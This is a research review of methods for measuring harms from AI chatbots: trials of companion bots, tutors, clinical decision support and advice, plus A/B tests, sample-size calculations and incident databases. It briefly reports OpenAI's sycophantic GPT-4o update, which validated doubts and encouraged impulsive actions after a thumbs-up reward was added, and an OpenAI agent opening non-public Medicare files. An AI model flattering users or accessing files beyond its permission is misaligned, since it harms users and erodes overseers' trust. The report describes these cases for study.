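Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomized the chatbot's behaviour instead. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and found a direction in its internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or asking about the user's life. Adding this direction makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder. Users would find this harder to override with their own instructions than a written prompt. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

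The main trial had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, to emotional topics or politics, and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 89% completed the trial, compared with 39% in the ChatGPT trial. A separate trial gave 1,506 people from the same pool a single conversation and surveyed them a month later.

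At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. By contrast, sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose faster with the warm versions and was about 6 points higher with them over the month. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also describe in addiction.

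People were randomly assigned to versions, so the model's behaviour caused the difference in separation distress. But that difference is between warm and cold versions, and most people use something in between. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was mildly warm by their measure. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, so a developer that removed only the most extreme behaviour might leave attachment unchanged or even increase it.

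Separation distress rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The increase could be an early sign of dependence, or the ordinary regret people feel when something they enjoy ends. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks.

One study measured "reliance" with items about wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using information it provided. Someone who followed a good tip about sleep would score higher. In the ChatGPT trial, a high "dependence" score required agreement with statements about being unable to bear losing the chatbot. The two scales measure different things, so their results can't be pooled.

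### Choosing a chatbot over a person

Reliance may begin with a change in whom people turn to, before any of these scales detect distress. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or a chatbot. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. People rated the chatbot's support above a human's only if they had asked for the chatbot. But talking to it made people more willing to choose a chatbot later, including those who had wanted a person. The human partner was another participant, a stranger typing messages, so the experiments don't show how a chatbot compares with a close friend.

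Shi and colleagues then examined the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial. Over the 28 days, participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when their conversations turned personal. Users partly determine whether a conversation turns personal, even when the topic is assigned, so this finding is less certain than those from the experiments.

Two analyses of the same 981 people gave different results on two measures of reliance. Fang and colleagues analyzed final scores and found that personal topics were associated with slightly lower emotional dependence. Shi and colleagues found that personal conversations were associated with a stronger preference for AI. These findings can both be true, since someone may come to prefer ChatGPT for discussing worries about work and still be able to do without it. A preference for AI is harmful only if it has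 bad effects, such as losing friends because the person no longer confides in them. Measuring such effects would take longer than four weeks.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. An average of 12 months later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using the service.

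Zhang and colleagues measured how intensively people used Character.AI, how much they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. They measured well-being by averaging six items on life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and social support. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who used it intensively a year later reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human contact.

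The year between the surveys is weaker evidence for this order than it seems. Once the analysis included later use, use at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being. The negative link runs through later use, which people reported in the same survey as their well-being and their time with others. A man who falls ill might stay at home, see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and his answers would fit the displacement theory. When Zhang and colleagues replaced later use with simulated values closer to use at the start, the link remained negative but weakened. That could mean that recent use matters most, or that people who feel bad use the service more.

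Half of the well-being items concern loneliness, belonging or support, so people who see others less would probably score lower even if their mood were the same. The estimated link between chatbot use and well-being through human contact is also small. One standard deviation more use is associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation more time with people is associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being for each standard deviation more use.

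#### What 37% retention can do

The 439 people who returned are 37% of the original sample. Such a loss can make two things look linked when they aren't. In an invented example, half of 1,000 people use a chatbot heavily and half lightly. A year later, 100 in each half are doing badly, so heavy use makes no difference. Among the light users, 44% of those doing well and 44% of those doing badly answer the second survey. Among the heavy users, half of those doing badly answer, but only a quarter of those doing well, because the others doing well are busy. The survey therefore finds a third of heavy users doing badly, compared with a fifth of light users.

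| | Doing badly, answered | Doing well, answered | Share doing badly among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 of 100 | 100 of 400 | 33% |
| Light users | 44 of 100 | 176 of 400 | 20% |

In total, 370 people (37%) answer. Among them, heavy users appear much more likely to be doing badly, although the true rate is 20% in both groups. The same response rate could have hidden a real harm if the heavy users who were doing badly had not answered.

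People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start of the study were less likely to return for the second survey, and so were people with higher well-being. This makes some simple comparisons misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this difference doesn't show that individuals became less satisfied. The first average includes all 1,182 people, while the second includes only the 439 who returned, who tended to be less happy from the start.

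About 60% of the original participants couldn't be contacted because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which Zhang and colleagues recruited them. Of the remaining 478 or so, some 92% answered. Few people seem to have refused because of the study itself, which is somewhat reassuring. But people may leave a site for paid surveys because they have found a job or fallen ill, and either would affect their well-being.

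#### What the Heckman correction assumes

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the missing people with a method from the economist James Heckman. It starts with a model of who returns, based on what researchers know about everyone from the first survey. A person returns if zγ + u is greater than zero, where zγ is the model's prediction from known traits and u stands for everything unmeasured. Among those who return, average well-being is then

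xβ + ρσ × λ(zγ)

The term xβ is the ordinary prediction of well-being, ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on returning and on well-being, and σ is the spread of the unmeasured influences on well-being. The term λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is large for people who returned despite a low predicted chance of returning. Something unmeasured must have brought them back, and if it also affects well-being, adding λ to the analysis corrects for it.

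The correction works only if the unmeasured influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution and the model of who returns is right. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate effect on their well-being. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had completed on Prolific. Someone who has completed thousands of paid surveys may be out of work or at home alone much of the day. If so, the number of tasks is related to well-being, and the correction can introduce new error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't remove all bias from unmeasured causes.

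The correction also can't account for people who were never in the sample. To join, users had to have been on Character.AI for more than a month and talked with at least three characters, and about half had used it for more than a year. This excluded anyone who left in the first week after a bad experience, and anyone who stopped after two weeks because they felt better and no longer needed it.

### When reliance counts as harm

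Many users say that companion chatbots help them. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more people said that their need for care and belonging was satisfied. Loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. Sahandi and Banks suggest that AI may meet an immediate need without ending a person's isolation. As with the Character.AI panel, a single survey can't establish which came first, so reverse causation is as much a reason to doubt that chatbots make people feel cared for as to doubt that they make people lonely.

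Attachment is not harmful in itself either. Kirk and colleagues note that in a healthy relationship between people, the early excitement fades while attachment grows. They worry about the same pattern in their trial because participants felt less understood at the same time. A widower who is attached to a chatbot and talks to it each evening may sleep better and still see his daughter as often as before. A student who talks to one until four in the morning and misses his classes is harmed, even if he enjoys every conversation.

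Some items on the problematic-use scale describe damage, such as lost sleep or lost interest in other activities. Another describes turning to the chatbot when feeling helpless or anxious, which the widower could agree with and which many people would say about a friend. A rise in the average score could come from either kind of item. Researchers could publish, alongside the average, the number of people who report a specific loss, such as sleeping badly on most nights because of the chatbot.

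Researchers could also test dependence by seeing what happens when regular users stop using the chatbot. A trial could ask a randomly chosen half of its volunteers to stop for two weeks, then compare the two halves' sleep, mood and contact with friends. If those who stopped were better off, their earlier use was probably doing harm. If they were worse off, the chatbot might have been helping them, or they might still have been going through withdrawal. Researchers would have to keep following them to find out which.

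## Randomized field studies

In a randomized field study, researchers decide by chance who uses a chatbot or which version they use. A study might ask half of a group of regular users to give up their chatbot for two weeks. Other studies give people a chatbot they didn't have before, or replace one version with another, in the school, clinic or app where people would normally use it.

Researchers first choose whether to randomize by person, school class, doctor or whole clinic, among other options. They then decide what the comparison group gets (no model, an older model, or the same model with safeguards), which outcome to measure and how long to wait before measuring it. A poor choice on any of these can lead them to miss harm that a product causes.

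### Better practice and worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI tutors with high school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, over four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third group had only traditional materials, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

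During practice, students with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than the group without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

Bastani and colleagues found the harm only because they also tested students without the tool; the practice sessions alone would have shown a large benefit. They think that students used GPT Base as a crutch and so learned less. A test of the model's outputs would probably have missed this, since a correct solution to a maths problem breaks no rule. By including GPT Tutor, they also showed that a change in design could prevent most of the harm, which they could not have learned by comparing a single AI tool with no AI.

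The experiment covered only a few hours of use, and some students may have caught up later. It also tested GPT-4, which is now an old model. The lost marks matter more if students will have to do this kind of maths without help.

In a later experiment, Alp Sungu, who also worked on the first study, and his colleagues randomized teachers at a chain of Turkish private schools. The experiment took place in spring 2025 and involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. The draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, has not been peer reviewed. Sungu suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. If he is right, the harm falls on students who may never have used the model, and a survey of its users would miss them.

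### Warnings for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but they don't have to follow it.

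*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied just under 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which had randomly given an AI decision-support tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain that difference, and only about 38% of patients answered the calls. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

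Randomizing clinicians rather than patients mattered because clinicians learn from the tool. In the AI group, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study. If Penda had switched the tool on for randomly chosen patients, clinicians would have applied what they learned to their other patients, and the two groups would have looked more alike.

#### Being offered a model and using it

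AI Consult also ran in the comparison group, but clinicians there could not see its output. Korom and colleagues could therefore measure the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, that share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings, so many of them were not acting on the advice. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues, and the share fell substantially.

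Korom and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compared all the clinicians who were offered the tool, whether or not they heeded its warnings, with all those who weren't. Including only the clinicians who heeded the warnings in the first group would reintroduce confounding, because careful clinicians may heed more warnings and also make fewer mistakes without them.

The effect of offering a tool can be much smaller than the effect of using it. Clinicians used an earlier version of AI Consult in about 60% of visits. Suppose that offering such a tool led to 3 extra injuries per 10,000 visits, and that the tool could cause an injury only when a clinician used it. There would then be 3 / 0.6 = 5 extra injuries per 10,000 visits where clinicians used the tool. A company that later persuaded every clinician to use it could expect a rate closer to 5 than to 3. The calculation fails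 if having the tool changes what clinicians do in visits where they don't use it, for instance if they check their own work less carefully.

#### A trial with patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tracked outcomes for Penda's patients. From April to July 2025, 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics treated 9,691 patients, and about half of the officers had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the patients nor the staff who called them on days 3 and 14 knew which group the patients were in.

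Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The split between the groups varied widely by clinic. Pipeline had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other, while Zimmerman had 1,088 and 401. If Zimmerman's patients did worse for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures would make AI look more harmful than it was. Such imbalances are more likely when a study randomizes 103 clinicians than when it randomizes thousands of patients.

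The adjusted result was not statistically significant either. It was compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients, so the tool is unlikely to have made them much more common.

The trial provides less evidence about serious harm. Doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events (27 hospital stays and 6 deaths) to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare injuries, and that finding no difference doesn't prove the two kinds of care are equally safe.

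#### Spillover between the groups

The two groups of clinicians worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases with each other. In 306 consultations, patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues point out that such spillover, in which a model affects people who were not supposed to have it, tends to make the groups more alike. This error is cautious when a study measures benefits, since the real benefit may be larger than the measured one, but it makes a product look safer than it is when a study measures harm.

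Randomizing whole clinics would reduce spillover but require more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 unrelated people. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how much patients within a unit resemble one another. Agweyu and colleagues assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a factor of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Randomizing whole clinics, which contributed about 580 patients each, would raise the factor to about 4.3 with the same ρ, so the trial would need nearly three times as many patients. It would also have only eight clinics in each group, so one unusual clinic could distort the result.

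### Advice that most people followed

The UK AI Security Institute study *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in a representative British sample to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight, the model gave advice on a problem with the person's health, career or relationships. These eight differed in the model's safety instructions, how concrete its advice was meant to be, and whether it had personal information about the user. In the ninth, people talked about their hobbies.

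Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even when LLM judges rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% followed it. Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

Averages can hide people who got worse, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted those who crossed a clinical threshold on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. About 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold on each questionnaire, at similar rates in all nine groups. Some 160 people got worse by this measure after taking advice from AI, but their rate was no higher than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. Without that comparison, these cases could have been mistaken for harm caused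 by the advice. The hobby group also used GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how many people would have got worse without any chatbot.

The trial could also have missed a moderate increase in deterioration. If the nine groups were roughly equal in size, only about 256 people talked about hobbies. If the true rate of deterioration was 7% in that group and 10% among those who received advice, the trial would probably not have found a statistically significant difference.

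Luettgau and colleagues randomized which conversations people had, but not whether they followed the advice. People who followed it improved more than people who didn't, though this may not be an effect of the advice, since people who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow more advice and feel better anyway. People in the hobby group who followed tips about their hobbies improved at least as much as people who followed the advice.

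For ethical reasons, they also had a second model check each reply and replace any that it judged harmful. They later reviewed GPT-4o's replies and found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial tested GPT-4o with a safeguard that ordinary users didn't have, but removing it might not have changed the result much. If half of those 22 people had been harmed, the overall rate would have risen by only about half a percentage point.

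### Comparison groups and the length of follow-up

A trial's comparison group determines what it measures. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of a chatbot that gave people feedback on their food diaries. One group's chatbot used fixed templates, a second group's used a language model to reword the messages, and a third group's also used the model to offer support with problems such as eating under stress. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial measured what the language model added.

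The language model added no consistent benefit or harm in the trial by Li and colleagues. They made 33 comparisons between pairs of groups, covering diet, mood and how much people used the chatbot. Two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. But only 81 people completed the trial, about 27 per group, and a simple comparison between groups that small would usually miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. The trial could therefore have missed a noticeable worsening in people's moods. One participant objected to a message suggesting that snacking can be a way to fuel the body, because they thought it might encourage bad habits.

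Other trials compare a chatbot with no chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split 486 American students between Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot, and a waiting list. Over six weeks, loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also reported more positive feelings. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Students on a waiting list know they are missing something, and those with the app may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

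The timing of the follow-up can also change the result. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) assigned 254 adults to either a single session with a chatbot called overit or a survey alone. The table shows how far their average distress scores fell.

| Time after the session | Fall with the chatbot | Fall with the survey alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
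| 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | 5.6 points |
| About a month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | 2.6 points |

Most of the later change came from the comparison group, who recovered without the chatbot. A trial that measured distress only after a year might find no difference, even if the session had spared people a few bad weeks. A trial could also miss harm if a model made people miserable for two weeks but the effect was undetectable at six months. About a third of participants didn't complete the seven-day survey. Those in the chatbot group saw a "breakup recovery score" before their session, which may have contributed to the effect.

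Some harms appear only after repeated use. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, distress about parting from the AI built up over weeks of daily use, which a single session could not have revealed. They measured depression, anxiety, well-being and loneliness on the same scales in this trial and in their single-session trial. People in the single-session trial spent a month without AI before the follow-up survey, so it could detect only lasting effects.

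A trial can find a clear effect without showing whether anyone was harmed. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial by Soh and colleagues, in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. The trial used standard questionnaires on career identity, and a lower score could mean that a student gave up a plan she had never thought through, and may be better off, or that she abandoned a good plan because the chatbot kept raising doubts. Researchers would have to follow the participants into their jobs to find out which had happened.

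### Experiments on live products

Developers can randomize far more people than academics can. In an A/B test, a company randomly divides some of its users between two versions of a model and compares what they do. It usually assigns each account to one version, because it can't measure the long-term effect of either version on someone who uses both. People with two accounts and families who share one still make the comparison less accurate.

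Companies often release new versions in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If a company picks the early users at random, those still waiting serve as a comparison group, but only until they get the new version too. To look for slower effects, the company can keep a small random share of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for several months. Comparing the two groups could show whether people with the new version gradually start using it later at night or come back more often when they are distressed.

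Companies mostly use these tests to measure what their systems already record, such as ratings, message counts and return visits. None of these is a measure of harm. For example, a student who sends twice as many messages may be learning more, but may also be sleeping less. A company could also survey a random sample of users in both groups about their sleep, friends and money, as academics do, but answering takes time and some users would ignore the questions.

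OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how a properly randomized test can miss a problem. The update, released on 25 April, made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

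OpenAI reported that the model had done well on its usual output tests and that the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because the other results were positive. In training, it had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

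The A/B test probably measured users' preference correctly, since people may well have preferred the new version. A larger test would have estimated that preference more precisely but still missed the problem. Approval is an especially poor outcome measure for this kind of defect because a flattering model is pleasant to talk to. Sharma and colleagues saw the same weakness in users' ratings of Claude.

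OpenAI's account doesn't show how many people the update harmed. To estimate that, the company would have needed to record what happened to users in both groups, such as how many quit a job or stopped taking medication. With a small test group and only a few days of exposure, it would probably have found too few cases to compare.

### How many people a rare harm requires

The required sample depends on how common the harm is and how much the model adds to it. In the invented example from the start of this report, 5 in 10,000 users suffered some harm in a year, against 4 in 10,000 without the chatbot. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

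n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r1(1 − r1) + r0(1 − r0)] / (r1 − r0)²

Here r1 is the risk with the model and r0 is the risk without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the model has no effect on the risk, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With r1 = 0.0005 and r0 = 0.0004, n is about 705,000, so the trial needs about 1.41 million people across its two groups.

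| Risk without the model, per 10,000 | Risk in the group offered the model, per 10,000 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 2,700,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 705,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 59,000 |
| 40 | 50 | 70,000 |
| 200 | 250 | 14,000 |

In the first row, only half of the people who are offered the model use it, so the difference between the groups halves and the trial has to be almost four times as large. The last two rows keep the 25% increase in risk but start from a more common outcome. Researchers can therefore run much smaller trials by studying people at higher risk, or by counting a milder event such as a visit to a doctor. If they count a milder event, they have to assume that it rises and falls with the serious one.

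A small trial in which nobody is harmed is only weak evidence of safety. If none of 2,302 people suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as about 13 in 10,000, which is more than the entire risk in the invented example. Agweyu and colleagues had the same problem in Kenya, where 17 patients in the comparison group and 14 in the AI group died or went into hospital. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. The researchers decided not to extend their trial, partly because of the cost.

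Few organizations could run a trial with 1.41 million people. A company with 800 million weekly users would need fewer than one in 500 of them and could assign them quickly, but it doesn't have their hospital records. A national health service or large insurer has those records but doesn't control the chatbot, so the two would have to work together and get users' permission to link their data. Users who agreed might differ from those who refused. This would not bias the comparison within the trial if they agreed before being assigned, but the result might not apply to everyone else. Even a country with excellent national health registers could be too small for such a trial, which would need nearly a quarter of the population in Denmark.

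A harm that takes a year to appear requires a year of follow-up, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for a particular time because newer versions may behave differently. To study rare and slow harms, a company might do better to randomize a lasting feature, such as memory of earlier conversations or a reminder to take a break, and keep the assignment fixed as the models change.

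### Whom researchers may expose

Researchers must not assign anyone to a treatment they expect to cause serious harm, but they can compare two versions of a chatbot when nobody knows which is better. Li and colleagues wrote that a trial of an open-ended nutrition chatbot would have been too dangerous to allow. The Turkish experiment was acceptable because the researchers could reasonably hope that both tutors would help, although one turned out to be harmful.

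Precautions that protect participants also remove some of the harm a trial is meant to measure. Luettgau and colleagues filtered the advice, told people to treat it with caution, gave them details of mental health support and limited them to one conversation. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed emergency care. An independent board reviewed safety after their first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Someone who talks to an unfiltered chatbot for six hours a night during a crisis has none of these protections, and no trial would enrol them under those conditions. Results from volunteers who are mostly well therefore tend to understate the risk to the people most likely to be harmed.

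Researchers can avoid part of this problem by randomizing who gets a protection. Suppose a company doesn't know whether its new safeguard for long conversations about self-harm works. It could give the safeguard to a random half of its users first. The other half would be no worse off than before, and the difference in harm between the groups would show how much the safeguard prevented. If the company already had good evidence that the safeguard worked, making half of its users wait would be hard to defend. Researchers can also encourage a randomly chosen group to use a chatbot less. This exposes nobody to more risk from the chatbot, though some people may lose support they relied on.

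Companies face fewer formal barriers to randomized studies than academics do. The Kenyan trial needed approval from an ethics committee and signed consent from its patients. A company can run an A/B test on users who have only accepted its terms of service and often don't know about the test. Users expect products to change, and asking for their consent to every minor change, such as a new font, would be impractical. But a test that changes how a chatbot responds to a person in despair is closer to a medical trial. An outside committee could review such a test and set rules for stopping it early.

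Randomized studies of deliberate misuse are more restricted, because researchers may not randomly give a model to fraudsters or would-be poisoners and count the victims. They can give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills, let a random half use the model, and compare the two groups' success rates. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the model has added to their ability. Estimating the damage from that 10-percentage-point difference would require knowing how many people want to commit the crime, how many of them would try, and how often the police or the victim's bank would stop them.

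## Incident reports and incident databases

Most randomized trials are too small to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Incident databases can record such rare harms because they collect cases that somebody has already noticed and linked to an AI system. A single case can alert a developer to a danger that nobody had thought to test for. But the databases leave out everyone who used the same system without harm, and several obstacles can keep a case from reaching them.

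### From an event to an entry

In an invented example, a woman in a small Portuguese town loses her housing benefit and asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. The chatbot tells her thirty days, but the limit is fifteen, so she appeals too late and loses her flat. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that such a case must pass to appear in a public database.

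Suppose a chatbot gives a woman the wrong deadline for a benefit, and she loses money as a result. Her case has to pass six filters to enter an incident database. She has to find out that the deadline was wrong and blame the chatbot rather than herself or the benefits office. A record has to survive, and there may be none if she has deleted the conversation. She has to tell someone who will report it, such as a local journalist. The database then has to pick up an article in Portuguese, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, one case in 64 would become an entry.

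The cases that reach incident databases are a biased sample. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain publicly, such as a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. Slow, scattered harms are the ones they expect databases to miss, such as a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where no journalist is investigating.

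An editor makes the final decision on whether an event counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mostly from news articles. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to consider whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate.

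To decide whether a system caused a harm, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Trials estimate this counterfactual with hundreds or thousands of people, but an editor has to judge it from a few articles. In the Portuguese case, the article may not mention whether the woman would otherwise have rung the benefits office or missed the deadline anyway. Atherton and McGregor say that the AIID records public allegations and doesn't rule on every one.

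The AIID includes near misses, so not every entry records harm that occurred. A voice-cloning scam counts as a near miss if a bank employee stops the victim from paying. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its safeguard worked. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard without a qualifying event.

The guide also classifies a study as an issue rather than an incident if it reports a pattern without identifying separate events. Under this rule, although a newspaper story about one man could add an incident, none would be added for the roughly 720 Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found markers of reality distortion.

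### Delay

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI didn't discover this until August, and it notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. People usually can't tell that an agent has opened their files, so a database that relies on reports from victims and journalists will usually miss such an incident until the company discloses it.

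Delays vary greatly by type of harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average delay of 170 days for 75 AIID incidents involving self-driving cars. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day.

Reporting delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many cases have yet to be reported. If 40% of incidents normally appear within three months, 20 reports about a recent month suggest that 50 incidents occurred. The correction fails if reporting suddenly speeds up, for example because a lawsuit has drawn press attention to the subject.

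### Three collections that overlap

MIT's tracker classifies the cases in the AIID and adds none of its own, although the two are often mentioned together with the OECD's monitor.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles and documents that people submit | Automatically collected news | AIID entries |
| Inclusion rule | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI, checked by an editor | Language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events | Whatever the AIID has accepted |
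| Size in 2026 | Entries numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of the year | 1,600 incidents |
| Severity | No score among the main fields editors fill in | OECD definitions separate incidents, serious incidents and disasters | A language model scores ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) |

A small group of people supplies most of the AIID's material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. The database's content therefore depends partly on what those people happen to read.

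The contents of an incident database also depend on what its editors decide to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 148 entries added from May to July. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election videos led him to search older news from Kosovo. As a result, Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. He warns readers not to read such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. At least eight of the 11 entries on chatbots and personal harm or violence concern events from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show a wave of new cases in summer 2026.

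The OECD's monitor depends less on individual contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's news supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the monitor works in four-day windows, so an article published a week later may create a second entry for the same event. The monitor also includes general articles about a danger. When they searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 85 entries for 2024 and 2025, but four cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

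MIT's tracker makes the AIID easier to search by type of harm, but its severity scores are uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' joint ratings at least that well, but this is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because the experts settled their differences before producing the joint ratings.

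### RealHarm and the moderation tools

Incident reports can help test safeguards as well as count harms. For *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the testing company Giskard reviewed more than 700 published incidents and kept 68 conversations. They required credible evidence, such as a screenshot or confirmation by a reliable news organization, and all or much of the conversation's exact text. They then wrote a safe version of each conversation by changing only the chatbot's replies, for a total of 136 examples.

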